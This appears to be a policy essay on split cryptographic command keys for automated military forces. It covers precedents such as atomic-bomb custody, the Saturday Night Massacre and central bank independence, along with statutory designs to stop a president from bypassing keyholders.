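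The exceptions soon replaced the rule. In 1956 the president approved the automatic transfer of all finished weapons to the military if any of several senior commanders declared a defense emergency. By 1957 the commission was using military officers as its custodians for these weapons at every base. Stricter rules in 1960 required a transfer order to come from the Joint Chiefs or higher, with a secret code word. But a custodian who received a written certificate with the right word had to release everything immediately. He checked that the order was genuine, like a missile crew comparing codes, but had no authority to judge whether it was wise.

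By 1966 the commission itself no longer saw a reason to keep the last weapons it held. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving them up, which would eliminate 36 positions and save $293,000 a year.

### Possession without a right to refuse

No president had to fire a commissioner to get the bombs, because the commissioners had no lawful way to refuse. Their protection from removal therefore made no difference, though it was as strong as the law then allowed and *Humphrey's Executor* was good law throughout these twenty years. A statute that gave keyholders secure jobs but also let the president "direct" them to sign, or to pass their shares to someone else, would repeat the mistake. Such a clause might look harmless. Congress reenacted the 1946 clause with only small changes in 1954, and OpenJurist's *42 USC 2121* reproduces it as part of the U.S. Code.

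Cryptography would let a keyholder defy an order to sign for longer than a commissioner could have held on to the bombs. Five hundred soldiers could have taken the bombs from eleven civilians, but they could not take a key share that only the keyholder's memorized passphrase could unlock. A keyholder who refused would still be breaking the law, and the president would have good cause for dismissal even under the strictest reading of the old removal statutes. To avoid that, Congress would have to write the right to refuse into the law. It would then face the constitutional objection that it was giving somebody other than the president a share in command, an objection that section 6 had let it avoid in 1946.

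The commission's slow loss of custody is also a warning about readiness. Each transfer had a respectable military reason and weakened the commission's case for keeping the rest. A command key would face the same pressure if the rule covered defense against sudden attack, because every exercise in which a keyholder was late would become an argument for an exception.

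## What a removable keyholder can still do

The counting test *p* + *r* ≥ *t* treats a keyholder whom the president can replace as having already signed. That is reasonable for working out who eventually wins, but it leaves out the delay and difficulty of replacing someone. A president who has to fire a defense secretary to get an order signed must find a replacement willing to sign, wait until that person has a working share, and face the public reaction.

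A removable keyholder might therefore still restrain a president in four ways. The keyholder can refuse, and so might the successors. Finding a willing successor can delay the order. The firing can make the dispute public. And a president who expects all this may never give the order. The best-known American case of officials refusing one after another was on a single evening in October 1973, though that dispute was over a dismissal, not a military order.

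### The Saturday Night Massacre

In May 1973, Attorney General Elliot Richardson appointed Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, as special prosecutor to investigate the burglary at the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building and any part that President Nixon and his staff had played in it. A Justice Department regulation allowed Cox's removal only for "extraordinary improprieties". Cox subpoenaed Nixon's tapes of White House conversations, and on 12 October an appeals court ruled that Nixon had to hand them over. A week later Nixon offered to let a senator listen to the tapes and summarize them, but Cox refused the same evening.

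The next day, Saturday 20 October, Nixon ordered Richardson to fire Cox. Richardson refused and resigned. Nixon then gave the order to the deputy attorney general, William Ruckelshaus, who also refused and left. The White House announced that it had fired Ruckelshaus, but Nixon wrote to Robert Bork, the solicitor general and next in line, that Ruckelshaus had resigned. Bork was sworn in at the White House as acting attorney general and discharged Cox "effective at once" in a two-sentence letter.

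Bork was not an obvious crony. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both promised congressional committees not to interfere with the prosecutor. Bork had made no such promise, and he later said that he had thought the order valid. He considered resigning afterwards so that nobody would think he had obeyed the president to save his job, but by his account Richardson and Ruckelshaus, who had just refused the order, persuaded him to stay for the good of the department. He wrote in his memoirs that Nixon had promised him the next seat on the Supreme Court.

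In *Nader v. Bork*, Judge Gerhard Gesell held on 14 November 1973 that the firing was illegal, because the regulation had the force of law and the government admitted that Cox had committed no extraordinary impropriety. Bork had repealed the regulation three days after firing Cox, then issued a nearly identical one less than three weeks later. Gesell called this "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox. He also held that the promises to the Senate, which two officials had refused to break, had no legal effect. The regulation, though binding, had not stopped Bork from firing Cox.

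Gesell did not reinstate Cox. The N.Z. Press Association's *Cox's dismissal ruled illegal* reported that Cox had not joined the lawsuit and did not want the job back. A new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, was already at work. A keyholder could expect little from a ruling like this, which came 25 days after a firing that took one evening.

### What the evening cost Nixon

Western Union's Washington office received 71,000 telegrams about the firing in 36 hours. Within a week, a poll for NBC News found 44% of Americans in favour of impeaching Nixon and 43% against, and his approval rating fell to 27%. The House began its impeachment process ten days after the firing. Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, Jaworski, with better protection than Cox. Under the new regulation, the president could not have Jaworski dismissed, even for extraordinary improprieties, without a "consensus" among certain leaders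 of Congress. Jaworski kept pursuing the tapes, and Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974.

The two refusals therefore didn't protect Cox, but they probably did a lot to bring Nixon down, because they showed the public that the president's own senior lawyers thought he was wrong. The tapes and other things also hurt him, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from that Saturday.

Nixon's aim also made him unusually vulnerable to a backlash, because he needed the investigation to stay closed and public anger revived it within two weeks. By contrast, an order to send armed units into a building achieves its purpose in hours, and no later appointment can reverse it. Despite the backlash, Nixon remained president and commander in chief for more than nine months after the firings.

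The political damage also varies. In February 2025 seven senior Justice Department officials resigned after the department ordered prosecutors to drop corruption charges against Eric Adams, the mayor of New York. Some commentators called the resignations the "Thursday Night Massacre". Within days other officials signed the request asking the court to dismiss the charges, and Congress did not open an impeachment. Trump's party controlled both houses, while Nixon's had controlled neither.

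### How likely is it that everyone refuses?

A simple model gives a feel for how much refusals alone can do. Suppose the president needs one more signature and can keep replacing the person who holds that share. If each person independently refuses with probability *q*, the chance that the first *k* people all refuse is

$$q^k$$

| Chance that each person refuses | All of 1 refuse | All of 3 refuse | All of 10 refuse |
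|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 60% |

An 80% chance of refusing is high for people who will lose their jobs over it. Even if each person is that likely to refuse, a president has about an even chance of getting a signature by the third person, which is how many Nixon needed, and only an 11% chance of being refused by ten in a row. The Vacancies Act often makes hundreds of people eligible to fill in, and the chance that a hundred of them all refuse is about one in five billion.

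Requiring several signatures helps somewhat, because the president must get every one. In the earlier 5-of-7 example, he needed signatures from four officials he could replace. If he tries up to ten people for each of the four seats, the chance that he fails to get a signature from at least one seat is 1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁰)⁴, or about 37%.

Officials don't refuse independently, because everyone in the sequence is judging the same order, and assuming that they do understates in one respect how much protection the keyholders provide. Suppose that 98% of officials would refuse half of the orders a president might give, because those orders are shocking, and only 62% would refuse the other half, which are murkier. The average refusal rate is still 80%, but the chance that ten officials in a row refuse rises to about 41%, nearly all of it from the shocking orders. A series of removable keyholders is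 therefore a much better safeguard against a plainly criminal order than against one backed by a plausible legal memo.

But presidents don't pick successors at random, and this probably matters more. Nixon went down the line of succession, but a president with a few days to spare can ask around first. If two people drawn at random each have an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that both refuse is 64%. If the president finds a replacement with only a 20% chance of refusing, that falls to 16% (0.8 × 0.2). If he gets a firm promise before he fires anyone, refusal does almost nothing except delay him for the time it takes to make the change.

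Central banks provide good evidence that governments do choose people this way. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) examined 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. It rated each governor's independence at the time of appointment using biographies, press coverage and a survey answered by 262 economists. Later governors were no more independent than earlier ones, even though many of these countries had passed laws to protect their central banks from politicians. Where the bank had also gained control over monetary policy, reforms meant to insulate the governor were associated with noticeably less independent appointees. The paper's explanation is that politicians who lose one means of control make more use of another. A president who has to share a command key would have the same reason to care who gets the other shares.

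Choosing a successor carefully doesn't always work, however. A leader who picks the wrong person can replace him too, but only if there is time. Quartz reported that in July 2019 President Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed the central bank governor, a year before the governor's term ended, and named the deputy governor to replace him in the same decree. Erdoğan's quarrel with the bank over interest rates continued. The former deputy lasted sixteen months as governor, and the next governor lasted a little over four, according to Ioannidou and colleagues.

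In the model, the original keyholder's chance of refusing is also fixed at 80%, but the threat of dismissal may lower it. If half of the people who would refuse in a secure job would sign to keep an insecure one, that chance drops to 40%, and the president usually doesn't need to fire anyone. A keyholder may also reason that refusing will only bring in a worse replacement who will sign this order and every later one. This reasoning can be an excuse, but it is dangerous because it can also be correct.

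### When delay is enough

Delay helps only if replacing the keyholder takes longer than the order can wait. If a replacement takes *d* days and the order can wait *T* days, the president can ask about 1 + *T*/*d* people, rounded down. Suppose the order can wait three days and each keyholder still has an 80% chance of refusing. If the president can install a new keyholder every day, he can ask four people, and the chance that they all refuse is 41%. If each replacement takes two weeks, he can ask only the original keyholder, and the chance of refusal is 80%. Slower replacement roughly doubles the chance that the order is refused, even though no individual keyholder is more likely to refuse.

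The dismissals of 2025 showed how fast a president can remove people. A keyholder may therefore cause a delay of only an afternoon, unless the key system itself makes it slow to give his replacement a key share.

How long an order can wait varies much more. When missiles are on their way, a single refusal can determine whether the order is carried out, but it would also do the most harm then. A planned invasion can usually wait for months, long enough for a president to replace a whole cabinet. Delay is most useful against an abuse with a deadline. A president who wants to stop Congress from counting electoral votes on a particular day, or to break up a demonstration that will end by itself, gains nothing from a signature that arrives a week late.

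In other cases, delay helps only if other people act during it. When Edwin Stanton refused to leave the War Department in 1868, the House impeached the president within three days. A judge could use the time to issue an order, or the other keyholders could consult each other. If nobody else acts, the president gives the same order a few days later.

A keyholder who wants to gain time may do better to ask for the legal opinion in writing than to refuse outright. A president can fire someone for refusing and announce that he needed a decisive team, but firing someone for asking to see a legal opinion is more awkward. Answering the request might also take longer than firing the keyholder.

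### Who finds out

Richardson and Ruckelshaus resigned on a Saturday night, and the Sunday papers reported it. But a keyholder who refuses a military order might have to keep quiet, because the order, the target and perhaps the existence of the operation would be classified, and telling a reporter could be a crime.

A departure is hard to hide, though, and people can draw conclusions from it. In 2021 Jens Weidmann, the president of Germany's central bank and a well-known critic of the European Central Bank's asset purchases, unexpectedly announced his resignation. Peter Tillmann and Moritz Grebe found in survey data that the news made people considerably less certain about future inflation, according to the Frankfurt research institute IMFS (2026). The study shows that ordinary people can notice when a known dissenter leaves, although Weidmann wasn't fired and uncertainty about prices is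 very different from alarm about a coup. If a president fired the defense secretary and then the attorney general on one evening, members of Congress would start making phone calls even if they didn't know about the order.

This effect depends on the public knowing who the keyholder is. The president could remove a little-known release officer in the Pentagon without any press coverage. It also depends on people being able to act on the news. Congress, the courts and the press turned the firing of Cox into a crisis for Nixon. If the order is meant to disable those institutions, publicity has to come before the order takes effect, so the effect again depends on delay.

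### Orders that a president never gives

Deterrence might be the most valuable of the four effects, though it seldom leaves a record. A partial exception came in January 2021, when Trump was considering replacing the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, with Jeffrey Clark, a Justice Department official who wanted the department to cast doubt on the 2020 election result. At an Oval Office meeting on 3 January, senior officials told Trump that the department's leaders would resign together if he did. He left Rosen in place.

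At the January 3, 2021 meeting, Trump could have dismissed everyone in the room, and he already had a willing successor to the acting attorney general. But he faced the prospect of many resignations at once, three days before Congress was due to count the electoral votes. Nixon had faced refusals one at a time and had committed himself before the second. Removable keyholders would probably deter a president more by warning him together, and early, than by refusing in turn.

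Deterrence works best on a president who is acting on impulse and expects to stay in politics. It is much weaker against one who has planned ahead, since he can put compliant people in place when nobody is paying attention. It is also weak against one who thinks he will lose power or go to prison unless the order succeeds, because he has little to fear from a scandal.

### Does an insecure job change an official's decisions?

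Nobody has data on whether keyholders would give in to save their jobs. The best substitute is again central banking. Politicians often want central banks to lower interest rates, and governors' job security differs a lot between countries. Low rates tend to raise inflation later, so researchers can look for the results of giving in.

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scores the legal independence of central banks and counts how often their governors changed, using data on up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. A legal term of four years was not enough to protect Argentina's governors. By tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

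In industrial countries, stronger legal independence for central banks went with lower inflation. In developing countries, inflation had no visible link to legal independence, but it was higher where governors changed more often. By their estimate, a drop in governors' average tenure from four years to two went with money losing an extra 7% of its value each year. They suspected that independence suffers seriously once governors change more often than every four or five years, because a governor then tends to leave before the politicians do.

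Later work has considerably weakened this seemingly strong evidence that insecure officials give in. High inflation may lead to governors being replaced, rather than turnover leading to inflation, and Cukierman and colleagues themselves found that the influence ran in both directions. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?*, used data on 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and confirmed that a governor was more likely to be replaced when inflation was high. Once they allowed for this, turnover no longer had a significant link with inflation. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) had already reported that any such link was significant only when the sample included countries with very high inflation.

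Turnover is also a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish retirements from purges. Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One*, found that turnover raised inflation only when the governor left early or the replacement came from the government's own ranks. Those changes are much closer to a president replacing a keyholder.

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, went further by reading the news coverage of 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They judged 50 of the changes to be politically motivated. The governors replaced for political reasons had served 3.4 years on average, against 6.1 for the rest, and 30% of their successors belonged to a political party when they took office, against 4% after the other changes. After a political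 replacement, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose relative to economies that had no such change at the time. Economic growth also picked up for a while, which gave the politicians some of what they wanted.

These results are good evidence that firing a governor and installing an ally changes policy, but weaker evidence that governors change their decisions for fear of being fired. A fearful governor may be nearly invisible in the data because, as Cukierman and colleagues pointed out, an obedient governor can stay in office for a very long time. Iceland had the lowest turnover and the highest inflation of the industrial countries in their sample.

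### Nixon, Trump and the Federal Reserve

In the United States, researchers have studied pressure on officials who stayed in their jobs. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials in presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon accounted for 160 of them and Bill Clinton for six. In each of the last two quarters of 1971, with an election a year away, Nixon talked to the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, 17 times. Nixon wanted lower interest rates, and Burns reportedly gave in.

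Drechsel used that episode to separate pressure from ordinary consultation, since presidents also call the Fed for advice in a recession. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade without raising economic growth. His method assumes that pressure lowers interest rates and raises prices at first, so it measures how large and lasting the effect is but doesn't test whether it exists. The estimate also relies heavily on one president and one chairman, although he got similar results when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s.

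Trump pressured the Fed in public. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) measured how traders' bets on future interest rates moved in the minutes around his tweets attacking the Fed. If traders had thought the Fed immune to pressure, the bets shouldn't have moved. On average, each tweet lowered the expected rate by 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), equivalent to raising the chance of a normal quarter-point cut by about one percentage point. Across all the tweets, the total fall was 10 basis points for bets on the near future and 27 for those further ahead, and several times larger when measured over a whole day.

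Those numbers measure traders' beliefs about the Fed, which can be wrong. But Bianchi and colleagues also found that actual interest rates fell in the months after the tweets, and bad economic news did not seem to explain the drop. One possible reason is that the Fed pays attention to market expectations, so Trump could have influenced it by moving the market, even if no official was afraid of him.

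### From interest rates to a single military order

None of these studies estimates *q*, the chance that one person refuses one order. They measure averages over years. A central banker under pressure can cut interest rates by a quarter of a point, hope that it does little harm and reverse the cut a few months later, but a keyholder either signs or doesn't, and can't take back the signature once the machines have acted.

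It is hard to say whether keyholders would refuse a president more often than central bankers do. Signing off on an unlawful attack could lead to prison or years of guilt, and a quarter-point rate cut carries no such risk, so refusals should be more common among keyholders. But a central banker has weeks to decide, a research staff and published data, while a keyholder may have an hour and may get most of the facts from the people who want the signature. An official who is unsure will often defer to the president, even without fear of being fired.

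The finding about selection probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on the type of decision. If an official can block something a president wants, the president has a reason to appoint an ally. That reason may be even stronger for a command key, because the president might need only one signature, once. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2010) found that political instability, regime instability and elections all make a central bank governor more likely to be replaced early. A keyholder's refusal would also be most needed during a disputed election.

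Nixon's two confrontations suggest that job security may matter less than people expect. Burns had for-cause protection as a Federal Reserve governor, but he was also Nixon's friend, and he reportedly gave in. Richardson served at Nixon's pleasure, but he had given the Senate his word, and he refused. Two cases can't establish a rule, and Richardson's refusal held for only a few hours because Nixon could replace him. But they are a reason to consider who can fire a keyholder and also whom the keyholder owes something to.

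## Rules that keep a share from passing with the office

A president gains nothing by firing a keyholder until someone more willing has a working share. Lawmakers who accept that the president can dismiss anyone in the executive branch can still make it hard for the keyholder's successor to get the share.

The earlier 5-of-7 scheme shows how much such rules would help. Its keyholders are the president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the attorney general, the director of an authorization board, the speaker of the House and a senior federal judge. Suppose the first four want to send automated units into an American city and the other three refuse. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably fire the director. If a central issuer then gives the director's share to a compliant replacement, the president has the five signatures he needs.

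### No share until the Senate confirms a successor

Congress could make the share lapse as soon as the office falls vacant. An acting director would run the board without a share, and the president would have only four signatures until the Senate confirmed a new director. When Trump replaced General Brown in 2025, a friendly Senate took seven weeks to confirm the successor. Many abusive orders would lose their purpose in that time, but the rule would do little to hinder a president who replaced the director months ahead.

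The threshold has to stay at five after a share lapses, as it does in Shamir's scheme but not in every scheme. In *Secret sharing scheme based on hashing* (2023), revoking a share lowers the threshold by one, so firing the director would turn 5-of-7 into 4-of-6, and the president already has four shares. That design also lets a central dealer keep spare "controlling" shares and use one to replace the revoked share, which would help the president just as much.

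Opponents of these rules would probably argue that a president can give an acting official full powers whatever Congress provides. The Justice Department's *Temporary Presidential Designation of Acting Board Members of the Inter-American Foundation* (2025) bases a similar claim on the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. O'Connell (2025) replied in *Can the President Appoint Principal Officers Without the Senate?* that no court had ever accepted that claim. A judge soon rejected it in a lawsuit by the foundation's president, Sara Aviel, and the government dropped its appeal in September 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aviel v. Gor*. The judge in *RDI v Marocco* (2026), a case about a sister foundation, reached the same view in July 2025.

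But O'Connell concedes that a president may have this power in an emergency. Her example is the sudden wartime death of a defense secretary whose office the Vacancies Act doesn't cover. An empty keyholder's seat during an attack would be very similar. The lapse rule is easier to defend than a ban on acting officials because it lets the president fill the office at once and withholds only one of its functions. It also relies on the Senate's right to decide whom to confirm, which the U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Slaughter*.

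Aviel's case also shows how the rule could fail in practice. Two days after her dismissal in February 2025, her staff learned that Trump had named an acting board chair, Pete Marocco. He told a Treasury service centre to terminate the foundation's contracts, and nearly all of them had been terminated before the judge ruled in April that he had no authority. At the sister foundation, according to O'Connell, employees kept the administration's team out of the building until it came back with U.S. Marshals. The people running a key server would get the same kind of instruction, possibly from officials accompanied by marshals. The system therefore has to make it impossible, not just forbidden, for them to give an acting official a share.

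### Reissue only with the other keyholders' help

Removing the central issuer keeps a share from passing with the office. Five of the six remaining keyholders would have to help make the new director's share, so the president would need help from the speaker or the judge, just as he does for the order itself.

*Pivot* (2026), a paper on passing a key to a new group of servers, considers a holder who sabotages the transfer by sending out pieces that fit together perfectly but encode the wrong number, which leaves the new group with a different key. *Pivot* prevents this by making each holder prove that the pieces come from the genuine share. Without that proof, a single keyholder could disable the whole force while appearing to cooperate.

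A president would object that this rule lets other officials veto someone he nominated and the Senate confirmed. The objection is strong because the Constitution gives neither the speaker nor a judge any say in whether a confirmed officer may do the job. A court might well treat reissuing the share as a clerical duty and order the holders to do it.

Combining the two rules would solve most of these problems. The holders would have to refuse a share to anyone the Senate had not confirmed, and cooperate once it had. They would have no discretion to abuse, and outgoing officials could not lawfully cripple a new president. The speaker would also find it harder to treat a request during a crisis as routine paperwork, because the law would forbid it.

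The rule would still fail if the Pentagon insisted on a backup copy of the key, because whoever held it would again be a central issuer.

### Quorums and supermajorities

The Congressional Research Service lists quorum and supermajority requirements among Congress's options after *Slaughter*. Some commission-style agencies, such as the National Transportation Safety Board, already have a quorum set by statute, though many don't.

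The 5-of-7 threshold in the example is already a supermajority rule, but it doesn't ensure broad agreement because the president can choose all five signers. Congress could reserve a share for the other party, as it reserves seats on many boards, but the president would probably find a member of that party who agreed with him.

Once the president has five signatures, the speaker and the judge need never hear about the order. A quorum of six would change that. Five keyholders could still approve an order, but at least six would have to take part in the decision, so the speaker or the judge would know beforehand and could go to a court or to Congress. The drawback is that both could stay away, which would block the order as surely as a threshold of six. It would be better to send every order to all seven keyholders an hour before it takes effect. That would give the same warning without a veto,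 though it would make the order less secret.

Congress would defend a quorum as an ordinary procedural rule. A president's lawyers would answer that such rules are for agencies that regulate companies, and that the commander-in-chief clause makes military orders different. A duty to notify would probably survive that argument more easily than a quorum.

### A waiting period and notice to Congress

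Congress could let the president fire a keyholder immediately but keep the successor's share inactive for, say, 30 days. It could also have the system notify Congress automatically when a holder is cut off. The president in the example would have four signatures for the first month and five after that. The weapons can't enforce the wait, because the signature looks the same whichever shares produce it, so the successor must not receive a working share until the period ends.

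Congress has been moving towards requiring notice when senior officers are removed. According to Defense One (2025), the agreed text of the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the defense secretary to tell Congress within five days after removing a service's top lawyer early, and to state the reason. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes similar proposals for generals and admirals in senior posts in both the House and Senate committee versions of the next defense bill. The Senate version would also require a fuller report within 30 days.

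For a keyholder, these deadlines allow notice to come too late. If the president fired the director on Monday and used the share on Wednesday, a notice that reached Congress on Saturday would still meet the deadline. Notice helps only if it arrives before the new share works and Congress wants to act on it, which a Congress led by the president's party might not.

A notice requirement is the least vulnerable of these rules to legal challenge because it doesn't stop the president from doing anything. A waiting period is more vulnerable, and how much more depends largely on what it delays. If it delayed the dismissal itself by 30 days, as with the inspectors general, a president could quote the Court's statement in *Slaughter* that Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work". If it delayed only the transfer of the share, the president could still remove the director immediately.

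### More shares for people the president does not appoint

If the president can remove the director, the president holds or can fill five of the seven seats, and outsiders hold the other two. Congress could add more outsiders, such as a state governor and a second judge. How much this helps depends on the threshold. The table assumes that all five people on the president's side sign and that each outsider independently has an 80% chance of refusing.

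| Scheme | Outsiders he needs | Chance that refusals stop him | Missing keyholders that disable the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-7, two outsiders | None | 0% | 3 |
| 6-of-7, two outsiders | 1 of 2 | 64% | 2 |
| 6-of-9, four outsiders | 1 of 4 | 41% | 4 |
| 7-of-9, four outsiders | 2 of 4 | 82% | 3 |

Adding outsiders without raising the threshold enough can weaken the check, because each one is another person who might say yes. A 6-of-9 scheme, for example, restrains the president less than a 6-of-7 scheme does. But a 7-of-9 scheme is more likely than a 6-of-7 scheme to stop an order that most outsiders oppose, and it still works when two people are ill or out of reach.

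Unlike the other rules, outside shares don't depend on removal law, which is a large advantage. Even if the president can remove an outsider from the scheme, as Roberts thought the president could have removed the chief justice from the Sinking Fund Commission, the seat stays empty.

A legal challenge would target the outsiders' right to hold shares at all. A court would probably strike down the speaker's share and might strike down the judge's. If it struck down both but left the rest of the original scheme in force, five shares would remain, the threshold would still be five, and the president could fill every seat. A statute that gave shares to outsiders would therefore need a clause suspending the authority to use the force if a court struck down those shares.

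Outsiders are also less independent than they appear in the table. The speaker often belongs to the president's party and may want what he wants. A governor or a judge has no intelligence staff and would have to decide based on what the Pentagon chose to tell them. Their refusals would be more reliable on questions they could check for themselves, such as whether a state's governor had asked for help.

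### Conditions on the money

Congress could bar the Pentagon from spending money to field automated forces unless their weapons require five signatures. A president who vetoed the condition would lose the funding too. Congress used the same pressure on Andrew Johnson in 1867. With this approach, Congress would also not need the veto-proof majority required to take back a power already given away.

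Such conditions sometimes work. The defense act for 2026 withheld a substantial part of Pete Hegseth's travel budget until Congress received unedited videos of airstrikes in the Caribbean, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that he was to hand the videos to the armed services committees on 17 December, the day its story appeared. But that demand was small enough to meet in an afternoon. A president who thought a key scheme made him a figurehead would fight much harder.

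A spending law can be challenged as unconstitutional. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that cut off the pay of three named government employees. A president would argue that if Congress can't directly require a second signature on his orders, it can't make one a condition of funding either. Congress would answer that it doesn't have to provide automated forces at all, an argument that is strongest before the forces exist.

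The condition may also weaken with time. Once the units are in their hangars, an order to use them needs no new money, so breaking the condition would put only next year's maintenance at risk. The condition may also expire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft from November, covers only the year ending 30 September 2027, so Congress would have to renew a condition in such a bill every year unless it made the condition permanent. The condition would be most effective if Congress withheld the money until inspectors had tested the finished weapons and confirmed that they rejected an order with four signatures.

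### What Congress was considering in 2026

Members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI in 2026, nearly all of them about whether a human decides to use force. The number of humans who must agree has received much less attention.

- **AI Guardrails Act** (Senator Elissa Slotkin, March). It would bar autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and would bar AI from launching nuclear weapons.
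- **Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act** (Senator Mark Kelly, 4 June). The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) would set requirements for human judgment in autonomous weapons' use of force.
- **HALO Act** (Senator Adam Schiff, 8 June). It would impose design standards to keep such weapons under "meaningful human control", according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now* (2026).
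- **Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act** (Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, 17 July). This bipartisan House bill would leave the final decision on lethal force to humans, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

Arms Control Today reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee included parts of Kelly's bill in its version of the annual defense bill, along with most of a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The House committee's version was sparser and deferred more to the Pentagon. A Senate vote to take up the defense bill failed on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Three months later, the full House had passed its version but the Senate's was still at the committee stage, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the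 House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add stronger limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

A human-in-the-loop rule and a split key protect against different things. If the president orders an unlawful attack and one loyal officer approves each target, the attack still meets the human-in-the-loop rule because a human made every decision. The president can also replace that officer.

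Slotkin's bill is the most useful to anyone drafting a key statute, partly because its waiver shows a weakness to avoid. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would let the defense secretary waive its rule on lethal force for a weapon system for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify to Congress that there were extraordinary circumstances and that the system erred no more often than trained human operators. Nobody else would have to agree, so the president would need only one removable official to suspend the safeguard. A key statute with a similar waiver would have an effective threshold of two, whatever number it set elsewhere.

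The same bill has a good way to keep the Pentagon from loosening the rules by rewriting its own directives. For other uses of AI in autonomous weapons, it would require compliance with Directive 3000.09 as "dated January 25, 2023", so that version would still bind the Pentagon even if it later issued a looser one. A statute on command keys could likewise require compliance with the technical rules for reissue as they stood on a specific date.

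### When a safeguard disarms the country

All of the stricter rules make it easier to lose the use of the force when keyholders are missing, whether because the president fired them, an enemy killed them or the Senate refused to confirm them.

Inauguration day is a problem even if nobody behaves badly. The old defense secretary and attorney general have usually left, and the director may have too. If their shares lapse, only the new president, the chairman, the speaker and the judge hold shares. Four shares are too few, so the country cannot use its automated forces until the Senate confirms somebody. In 2025 the Senate confirmed Hegseth four days after the inauguration, with the vice president breaking a tie. One more vote against him could have left the forces idle for weeks, and a hostile Senate could do the same to any president without passing a law.

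Congress could limit this, for instance by giving an acting official the share if the Senate has not voted on a nominee within 60 days. The confirmation rule would then become a long waiting period, and a president willing to wait would eventually get the share. That seems a reasonable trade, because the rule's main value is the delay.

An enemy has a strong reason to attack the keyholders, because killing any three of the seven would stop every automated unit in the country from accepting a new order. Most or all of the seven could be in one room for the president's annual address to Congress. Without a central issuer, the units could not accept new orders after such an attack until someone put a new key into the weapons. Cutting the keyholders' communications would have the same effect for as long as the outage lasted.

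The obvious remedy is an alternate for each keyholder, confirmed by the Senate in advance and holding a sealed copy of the share. To keep this from undoing the other rules, the alternate should be able to open the copy if the keyholder dies or falls gravely ill, but not if the keyholder is fired. Resignation has to count as a firing, since a president can force a keyholder to resign. Illness is harder, because a president could falsely claim that an uncooperative keyholder was gravely ill, so someone the president can't replace, such as a judge, would need to certify it.

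### A lower threshold for defense

Many of these drawbacks arise because the same threshold applies to both shooting down a missile and occupying a city. Congress could set two thresholds. Each keyholder would have two shares, one of a defense key that any two officials can use and one of a general key that needs five. The weapons would check which key had signed an order and accept only the kinds of order that key allows. The president and the defense secretary could then answer a missile attack in minutes, while an order to send units into a city would still need the speaker, the judge or a protected director.

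It is hard to decide what counts as defense. A president could call a demonstration an invasion, and a weapon can't verify the claim. The lower threshold is therefore safest when it depends on what the machine can do rather than on what the order is called. For example, a battery that can only hit targets high in the air could accept the defense key for everything, but a ground robot that can clear a street should never accept it inside the United States.

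Many weapons are neither purely defensive nor purely offensive. A drone that can shoot down other drones can probably also hit a car, so engineers would have to limit where it can fly or what it can target under the defense key, and they could get those limits wrong. Defensive orders could also expire after a day unless five people confirmed them. That would restrain a president who was drifting into a war, but a coup might be over in an evening, before the orders expired.

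There would also be steady pressure to widen the exception, as there was with atomic bombs in the 1950s. But a lower threshold for defense is probably worth the risk, because it answers the strongest objection to split keys.

### Would a court strike down the keys themselves?

All of these designs assume that Congress may require a second signature. If a court read Hamilton's warning in *Federalist* No. 70 as applying to that requirement itself, it would no longer matter when a share lapses.

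A court might strike down even a narrow requirement modelled on the Militia Act of 1792. The clause suspending the authority to use the force should therefore also apply after such a ruling, so that the president gains nothing by winning the case.

A Justice Department opinion may be a greater danger than an adverse court ruling. O'Connell notes that the department advised the White House on acting board members before it named Marocco, but published its opinion three weeks after the firings. A president could get a similar opinion that the key requirement was void and act on it the same day. The opinion wouldn't supply the missing signature, though, so the weapons would keep rejecting orders with four signatures until somebody altered them. The protection would then depend on who can alter them.

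### Who controls the software

Whoever can change the weapons' software can make them accept one signature, or none. This is the most serious practical objection to every design here, because the number of keyholders then doesn't matter. A software change is also the easiest kind of bypass to hide, since a military drone may get frequent updates and very few people would read the code.

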